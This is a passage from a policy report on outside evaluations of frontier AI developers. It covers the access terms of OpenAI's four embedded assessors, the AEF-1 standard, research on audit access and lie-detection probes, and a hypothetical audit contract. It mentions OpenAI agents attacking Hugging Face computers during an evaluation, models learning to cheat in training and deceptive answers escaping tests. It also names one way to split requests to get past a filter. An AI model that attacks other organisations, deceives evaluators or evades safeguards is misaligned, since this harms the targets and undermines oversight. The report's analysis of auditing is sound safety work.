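If there were five attempts and Apollo sees a random tenth of the records, the chance that it finds none of the attempts is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With half the records, the chance falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This calculation isn't possible if OpenAI picks the records. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's first selection omitted most of the agents' activity, apparently without intent to mislead.

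Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to supply, creates a security risk, or contains intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could be unfavourable. That promise is useful, but Apollo would find a breach hard to prove, because most unfavourable data about a model will also contain something OpenAI can call intellectual property.

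Goodfire's agreement resembles a technical collaboration more than an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models. Outside evaluators have rarely had this white-box access to closed models. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work and puts publication second.

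thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and passes on a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have declined. That can support two opposite conclusions about its independence. It gave up a great deal of money to remain separate, but OpenAI might also make another offer. In any case, OpenAI should not present the work to the public as an independent check merely because Goodfire appears on the same list as METR.

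### What Transluce may tell the public

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may read it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one.

The second restriction is more serious. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Suppose the main deception test catches 90% of deceptive answers from a released model, but only 40% from a stronger model that OpenAI uses internally. The public report could include only the first figure. Readers would conclude that the test works well, even though it misses most deceptive answers from the stronger model, where detection matters most. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal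 model, so the public has good reason to care about unreleased models.

OpenAI's reason is probably commercial, since competitors would learn from a published result that an unreleased model exists, and might learn how good it is. That reason no longer applies once OpenAI releases the model, but Transluce's account does not make clear whether the ban ends then too. Transluce expects to publish only "assessments conducted on released models", which could mean models already released when they were tested or models released by the time of publication. A fixed date would remove the doubt and would also cover models that OpenAI never releases. For instance, the contract could let Transluce publish on the release date or after six months, whichever comes first.

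Transluce secured several remedies. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions, so OpenAI has to consider how each refusal will look when published. Transluce may also disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It describes this right in connection with redactions, so the right less clearly applies to the ban on internal-only results. Transluce's final report will record the working conditions in the format of AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations.

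The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the example, the committee would see both figures. This prevents OpenAI's executives from hiding a bad result from the board by redacting it. But it helps customers, regulators and other developers only if the committee acts on what it reads. If the committee does nothing about an alarming report, the public may never learn that there was a problem.

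Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee, directly if necessary. Appealing to part of the organisation under assessment is weaker than appealing to an outside arbitrator, but much better than having to persuade the employee who made the original decision. If the six-week pilot begins on Monday 7 December, it will have 28 working days, excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day. A dispute that takes ten working days to reach the board from the contact person would use up more than a third of that time.

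### Apollo's rule on conversations with employees

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation "attestation", which is unrelated to the signed reports of the same name from secure enclaves. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

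Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days during a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it has its own evidence and can report the gap, subject to redaction. If its agreed access doesn't cover those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest. OpenAI may confirm the gap, say that the engineer was mistaken, or decline to attest. If it declines, Apollo presumably could write that it was unable to confirm something relevant to its conclusion about monitoring, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

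The rule's purpose is fair, because employees misremember, repeat rumours, and sometimes know only part of a story. A report that presented an engineer's casual remark as a finding could be badly wrong. The right to disclose a refusal also keeps OpenAI from secretly withholding a fact. But the fact may still remain hidden, and readers can only guess whether the refusal concerned two days of missing logs or something far worse.

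Asking for attestation may also reveal the source. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, so if Apollo asks about a monitoring gap, OpenAI can narrow the source to the few people who knew about it and had met the assessors. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't report a problem quietly through Apollo. After the dismissals in the autumn, some employees on the list would probably keep quiet too. Apollo could protect its sources somewhat by submitting requests in batches at the end of each stage and mixing facts from documents with facts from conversations.

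### What METR proposed and what it got

METR had published a proposal in October for assessing the alignment of a developer's models. OpenAI says in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is "less expansive" than that proposal.

| | METR's October proposals | The agreement of November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A broad survey of misalignment, to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents | Misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date |
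| Access | Ideally, code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and simulation tools | Samples from relevant checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records for that run |
| Incidents | Analysis of internal incidents, with Hugging Face as the example | Failures in that run, including any that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |

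METR's definition of "employee-like" access can be checked because it compares the evaluator with an employee who studies the same questions. Employees don't all have the same access, and an accountant at OpenAI presumably can't read the training code. If the two sides disagreed about the evaluator's access, they could settle it by checking what the company's own alignment researchers can open.

METR still received substantial access. Within the chosen run it sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments, whereas it saw GPT-5.6 Sol only at the end of training. A model may learn to cheat at any point in training, and a series of checkpoints can show when. It also makes sense to examine the largest run, because the company's strongest models probably come from it.

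Because OpenAI and METR chose the run in advance, METR can establish that misbehaviour occurred in it, but not how common misbehaviour is elsewhere. If METR finds none, OpenAI may be tempted to cite the result as evidence about its models in general. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, calls the details of the collaboration "extremely narrow" but considers the four agreements a reasonable first step.

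OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI intends it to be broader than their recent exercise, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreement.

### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce writes that its access goes beyond what external evaluators have generally had, but is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI and its critics are therefore mainly arguing about whether the company has abandoned Altman's promise or only started slowly.

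Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI's descriptions are consistent with her count. Those for Apollo and Transluce mention researchers who can provide context, but the one for METR's assessment does not.

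Von Arx also objected that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Slack would be more useful than more documents for finding out whether staff had raised a concern that never reached an official report. Access would also expose many messages about customers, personnel and unreleased designs. OpenAI could reasonably refuse unrestricted access and still let assessors search the channels of the teams they are studying.

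The three researchers whom OpenAI had fired in the autumn also objected. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already made a public commitment. Tomek Korbak told readers that the September promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to NPR. Both are in dispute with OpenAI, so readers should be cautious about their claims regarding its motives. But they saw its dealings with outside evaluators as employees, and the published terms support their description of the access.

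thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had included part of that in September, when it invited assessors to ask whether teams met the conditions of their safety cases. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 would come closer. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, but the two sides haven't finalised the details.

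In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet approved and seek formal statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

This is a fair defence of starting with pilots. A company that has never had outsiders in its training systems can learn a lot in six weeks, and mistakes in a small first agreement will be easier to fix. But it justifies the difference between the pledge and the contract less well, because Altman could have promised a pilot in September. OpenAI's responses to assessors' requests during the work will be better evidence. If Transluce reports in 2027 that OpenAI approved most of them, the slow start will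 look like ordinary caution.

### Anthropic, Faculty and METR

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which makes "independence and transparency" critical.

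Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may lack that independence if Anthropic classifies it as new. Anthropic keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship, so in that case Faculty's first report would need Anthropic's consent. Faculty also belongs to a consulting group that may want business from AI developers, so it has more to lose from a dispute than a non-profit that refuses payment.

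A probationary period has some merit, because a team that has never handled a developer's secrets is more likely to publish one by accident or misread the results of an unfamiliar system. Those risks justify a review for secrets and technical errors, but not a power to approve conclusions.

Probation could also affect which evaluators become established. Suppose ten new evaluators each write a report and four of the reports are harsh. If Anthropic blocked those four and stopped working with the evaluators who wrote them, the remaining six would be free to publish, but all would have started with a report Anthropic liked. Anthropic has given no sign of intending this, and it did not use its veto against METR's criticism that spring, which suggests the opposite. A contract could still reduce the risk by ending Anthropic's right of approval after one report or a fixed number of months, and by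 letting the evaluator announce any refusal.

METR, an established evaluator, has received much better terms. According to NDTV and The Wall Street Journal, it has employee-level access at Anthropic, the company can't veto its on-site findings, and staff may talk to it about anything outside certain closed categories. Employees who know which subjects are closed can speak more freely about the rest, whereas an OpenAI employee must be on an approved list before speaking to evaluators. By these accounts, Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what both companies promised in September than any of OpenAI's four agreements are.

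METR has also published findings that could create trouble for Anthropic. In a report of 5 November, it assessed how much the company was using AI to speed up model development. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors, and that some people in the field are calling for new regulation. Faculty appears not to have published a report by early December.

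## Proposed standard terms and audit laws

OpenAI's four embedded evaluators signed four different agreements in November 2026. Standard terms would avoid some of that bargaining and make tests easier to compare. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided power dynamic with the companies they assess.

### AEF-1

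The most developed standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, whose first version dates from December 2025. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Stosz chairs. METR staff also contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. The evaluator fills in a checklist about the conditions it worked under, and readers can consult the checklist alongside the findings. The table lists the main conditions, and its last column gives this report's suggested contract clause for putting each one into practice.

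| Condition | What AEF-1 calls for | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Payment and credits don't depend on the findings |
| Independence: conflicts | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts, including staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Each team member signs a declaration before receiving access |
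| Independence: judgment | The evaluator decides the scope, methods and presentation of results | The developer may correct facts but not conclusions |
| Access: the model | Open-ended queries at a minimum, and ideally the model's internals | The contract names the checkpoint and lets the evaluator write its own prompts |
| Access: computing power | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | The developer can't withdraw credits during the work |
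| Access: time | Enough for a thorough assessment | A minimum number of working days, not counting safety pauses |
| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods and working conditions | The evaluator may publish the completed checklist, including any access the developer refused |

METR used the AEF-1 checklist for its *Frontier Risk Report* and for its November assessment of Anthropic. Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI in the same way. AEF-1 binds a developer only if the developer agrees to the conditions in a contract. Otherwise, the standard relies on publicity, since an evaluator can report that it had too little time or access. A completed checklist therefore does not certify that the test was independent.

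The harshest published criticism concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor. It has no specific question about a job that ended last month, past consulting, or a pending offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

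Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the discussion itself, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which would arguably cover a job offer. But evaluators in a hurry tend to answer only the specific questions they are asked, so adding one about job discussions would make the requirement clear.

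A second gap in AEF-1 matters more for trade secrets. The standard bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now studies the internals of OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over the company. Even so, OpenAI has good reason to want a clause that keeps its designs from Goodfire's investors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the evaluators' September letter, is stricter on this point because it would bar AI developers from owning or governing embedded evaluators.

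AEF-1 also can't guarantee that an evaluator will be invited back. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the freedom to reach a conclusion from the ability to run a test and the means to keep testing. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Teams that designed tests without controlling the computers, data, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. An evaluator in that position can't repeat the test if someone disputes the result, so a contract should preserve the evaluator's access until the dispute ends.

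### A contract for company and university researchers

Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard contract based on a negotiation that began in spring 2024. A university team wanted to train an AI negotiator on millions of bargaining transcripts from a large online marketplace. Lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts over several months, mainly because the two sides could not agree on what the researchers would be allowed to publish.

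The company's first draft gave it "all results, reports, analytical models, inventions, software or methodologies developed during the research", which would have included the paper. The researchers joined the negotiation and proposed that the university own "The Science", which they defined as equations, model architectures, descriptions of algorithms, and figures that contain no company data. The definition also covered untrained models and models the team had trained only on public or simulated data.

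The resulting template is called PBOS, for Protect-the-Business / Open-Source-the-Science. It has three main provisions:

- The contract lists exactly what counts as the science.
- The company owns any model trained on its data. The university may use that model to run evaluations and publish findings, but may not distribute or sell it.
- The university releases the architecture, training code, benchmarks and paper under a permissive licence, and the company may use them free of charge.

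Training takes place on the company's computers. The company then has 30 days to check the paper for secrets, and can ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the work contains a patentable invention. It can't block the paper by calling the science confidential, because the contract has already ruled that out.

The template handles fine-tuning more clearly than the biological agreements do. If the team fine-tunes a public model on company data, the original weights remain public and the fine-tuned weights belong to the company. Ownership depends on whether proprietary data has influenced the weights, so nobody has to work out who contributed which part of the new model.

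The line is less reliable for other materials. A benchmark made from the marketplace's real transcripts would contain private data even if nobody had trained a model on it. Bergemann and colleagues count benchmarks as science, but their principle of exposure to company data would put this one on the company's side. A contract should classify each item by its exposure to company data rather than by its label.

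The template needs a larger change for outside testing. An evaluator's questions are untrained material, so PBOS would have the evaluator release them, which would ruin a private test. The developer's model is already trained and usually secret, so drawing a line before training doesn't help to divide it. The useful parts of the template are its precise definitions and limited review. It also makes sense to have engineers present when lawyers write the definitions, since a lawyer may not realise that word probabilities can reveal a model's design.

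The only evidence for PBOS so far is one successful negotiation, described by supporters of the template, one of whom works at eBay. They predict that the template would lead to more collaborations but acknowledge that this is a conjecture.

### OpenAI's playbook and "Frontier AI Auditing"

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations focuses more on how to run a sound test. It covers whether tasks reflect real use, which measures show that a safeguard works, how to check that findings are reproducible, and what to document. An evaluator who did all of this well would still need written approval to publish under one of the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025.

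To address the playbook's concern with reproducibility, a contract could require the developer to keep the tested version for a year in case a second evaluator has to check a disputed report.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own trade body, had already set out its members' practices for arranging outside assessments "where appropriate". That wording leaves developers considerable discretion over whether to arrange an assessment at all.

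In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an audit can justify to the access auditors have. They define four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is current best practice and would be the baseline for developers of advanced models. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

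Auditors' access would extend to training processes and records of how the company allocates computing power, in proportion to the audit's scope. Perhaps only some of the auditors would read the most sensitive material, on site and under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that the company won't show to outsiders. That would protect trade secrets, but auditors would have to check the summaries, as the Hugging Face investigators learned from GPT-5.6 Sol.

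Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it remains valid, and would lapse when they no longer held. If an auditor approved a safety filter in March and the developer replaced it in April, the developer could no longer cite the approval. Any testing contract would benefit from such an expiry term, because developers change their products far more often than they commission audits.

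These proposals resemble AEF-1 partly because several people, including Stosz, worked on both. The resemblance is weak evidence of wider agreement or that developers would accept the terms.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also covers the evaluator's notes, which most of the agreements described so far don't mention. It recommends rules for storing, reviewing and deleting them, or for placing them in escrow with a neutral third party. If a developer can read or delete the notes, it may discover the sources of a criticism or remove the evidence for it. Escrow would keep the notes available for an appeal without letting the evaluator keep trade secrets.

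### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulations to test whether more access always produces a better audit, as developers and evaluators often assume when they argue about access. They varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity its detector had.

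The detector, or probe, was a small neural network that the researchers trained to carry out the audit. For each of three tasks, they trained it with different combinations of the three resources, 64 times per combination, and compared the results. If two combinations performed equally well, an auditor could in principle trade one resource for another.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

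Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|.

Here f(x) is the prediction for a person x, and A is the person's group. If the classifier approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect lies by language models. The researchers scored these two tasks with AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

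| Task | Models | Effect of more queries | Effect of deeper access | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with moderately large probes | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| False responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Little, except for the smallest probes |
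| Lies | Four open-weight language models | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

To measure a fairness gap, an auditor mainly needs enough of the model's outputs, because the gap is a difference between averages of those outputs. An auditor that sees only the final prediction can do no better than guess whether a response is false, because a false response looks plausible.

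The lie-detection results are the most useful for a negotiation. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. A developer that refuses full white-box access could offer the activations from that one layer. Charnock and colleagues' three grades of access have no separate category for this arrangement, but it might give an evaluator most of the benefit of full access while exposing much less of the model.

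There are good reasons not to write these numbers into a contract. The classifiers had five inputs and were very unlike a leading model. The researchers trained the lie detectors on labelled examples, which an evaluator investigating a new model seldom has. The access needed also differed between the language models. With only the reply text, the score was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral.

The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. More access or data sometimes made performance worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. Goyal and colleagues are therefore right to want standards that match resources to the purpose of an audit. An evaluator looking for deception should ask for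 examples of several kinds of lie, and should not treat finding no lies of one kind as evidence about the others.

### What audit laws can settle

A law can require an audit that a developer would rather refuse, but its details determine how much is left to negotiate. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some AI incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty. The law covers "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The OpenAI agents were in an evaluation when they attacked. A testing contract can use a lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

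Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, took different approaches. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill left many details of testing to the certifying organisations, so an evaluator's access and right to publish would have depended largely on their rules and contracts.

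AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency if they carried out audits under state law, and would have given the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment could help a developer choose a competent auditor, but it wouldn't give that auditor access to a model.

Under the legal defence in SB 813, a developer that could choose a lenient certifier and keep the report secret might gain protection from lawsuits without making its model safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

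These descriptions are of the 2025 versions, and legislators often rewrite bills. California's two-year session ended on 30 November 2026, so a bill that had not passed by then has to start again. The other American measures to check are Illinois SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill, H.R. 9925, which lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Before relying on any of the four, a developer or evaluator should look up its status and find three provisions in the latest text:

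- On access, whether auditors are entitled to named materials, such as checkpoints and internal test results. If the law requires only "an audit", a developer might satisfy it by hiring someone who accepts the public API.
- On confidentiality, whether the law protects the auditor's unseen questions as well as the developer's secrets, and whether government copies are exempt from public-records requests.
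- On publication, who receives the full report, when the public gets a version, and who decides what to remove.

Anything those provisions don't cover is left to the contract. A confidentiality clause can't override a legal duty to disclose, so the contract should state that legally required disclosures are not a breach.

### An illustrative agreement

The following agreement is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. A developer plans to release a model on Monday 15 March 2027 and claims that the model's safeguards prevent it from giving usable help with cyberattacks. An auditor has written 400 private questions to test the claim, and a government tester provides a secure site and tests a version with reduced safeguards. All three agree beforehand that the released version passes if it gives usable help on no more than 20 questions, or 5%.

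| Material | Holder | Permitted users | Publisher | End of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the release version | Developer; one copy on an isolated machine at the government site | Named government and audit staff, for this test | Developer | The government wipes its copy within two working days, with the developer present |
| Reduced-safeguard version | Developer; one copy on the same machine, under a separate login | Two named government testers | Nobody | The government wipes its copy on the last day of testing |
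| Questions | Auditor; government tester during the test | Auditor and government tester; developer only for items released in a dispute | Auditor | The government deletes them, except for any sealed copy required by law; the developer keeps none |
| Answer key | Auditor; government scorers during the test | Named scorers and the referee | Auditor, once it has retired the question | Same as the questions |
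| Transcripts | Auditor for the release version; government for the other | Scorers and the referee; developer may use released items to repair faults | Auditor, for the release version, after removing hazardous details | The auditor keeps its set for two years; the government keeps only what the law requires; the developer deletes its copies after repairs |
| Scores | All three | Anyone | Auditor, for both versions | All three may keep them |
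| Report | Auditor | Developer and government tester for review, then anyone | Auditor, on release day or 60 days after testing, whichever comes first | The auditor keeps it public |

The isolated machine keeps the questions off the developer's servers, but the developer has to trust the government's security while the model is running. If the developer refuses, the parties could use an enclave or the developer's own servers. If they use the developer's servers, the auditor should plan to replace the questions afterwards.

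The auditor writes and owns the questions partly because American public-records law gives weaker protection to questions written by government staff. The parties also record a fingerprint of each version's weights and log any change to the safeguards.

The developer and government tester have five working days to review the draft. Silence counts as consent. They may correct factual errors, and they may ask the auditor to redact only:

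- a design detail on a list that the parties agreed before the test;
- hazardous instructions, or a weakness that the developer hasn't repaired, for up to 30 days;
- a question or answer that the auditor has not retired;
- personal data or classified information.

An unfavourable score does not justify redaction. Government testers already use some of these limits. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. UK AISI calls the exception to this default "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as hazardous datasets and methods of bypassing safeguards.

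The report marks every redaction and gives the reason for it. The auditor may also tell readers whether a redaction weakened the evidence for a conclusion. If the parties disagree about a redaction, a referee named in the contract has three working days to decide. The referee is an outside engineer with the necessary security clearance. If the decision is late, the auditor publishes the report without the disputed passage. The referee can't overrule a decision to classify information, but the auditor can disclose that the government removed something.

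Suppose the auditor sends its draft on Monday 1 March. The model gave usable help on 36 of the 400 questions, or 9%, so it failed. The developer says the auditor was too strict because some answers only repeated public manuals.

The contract lets the developer check the scoring without seeing the whole test. The developer may read ten of the 36 failed transcripts, which the auditor draws at random and then retires. It disputes four of the ten. If the same share of all 36 were scored wrongly, about 22 failures would remain, only just above the limit. The developer therefore has a serious case, and it appeals on 8 March.

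The referee rescores all 36 failures and a random 40 of the 364 answers that the auditor had marked as safe. Checking only the failures would be unfair, since it could lower the count but never raise it. The referee reverses eight failures, leaving 28, and finds one dangerous answer among the 40. At that rate there would be about nine in the full 364, although one case is a weak basis for an estimate. The report therefore gives 28 as the confirmed count, along with the likely misses and the auditor's original count of 36. The model still fails, because 28 is above the limit of 20.

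The finding applies only to these 400 questions. Even if they were a random sample of all requests of this kind, a score of 28 would imply a true rate of roughly 4.5% to 9.5%, so the auditor could not confidently say that the model would exceed 5% in general use.

The developer has also asked for three redactions. It wants to remove the score because a public score could hurt the launch, but the contract doesn't allow that. It wants to remove a description of how its filter sends requests to a second model, and the referee agrees because this was on the agreed list. It also wants to remove the auditor's sentence explaining that users could get past the filter by splitting a request over several messages. The referee postpones that sentence for up to 30 days so that the developer can fix the weakness. Meanwhile, the report includes a statement that an unrepaired weakness exists.

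The referee decides by Thursday 11 March, so the report can appear on release day. Under the contract, the developer may still release a model that failed. If it repairs the filter on 12 March, it may say so, but the score still applies to the earlier version. The auditor can retest the repaired version with the 390 questions that the developer hasn't seen.

The government tester's superiors might order it to stay silent, as happened to CAISI, but the auditor could still publish because it owns the report. But if they classified the finding itself, the referee could not help. The auditor can reduce this risk by keeping classified material out of its questions and asking the government to confirm in writing, before the test begins, that the scores will be unclassified.
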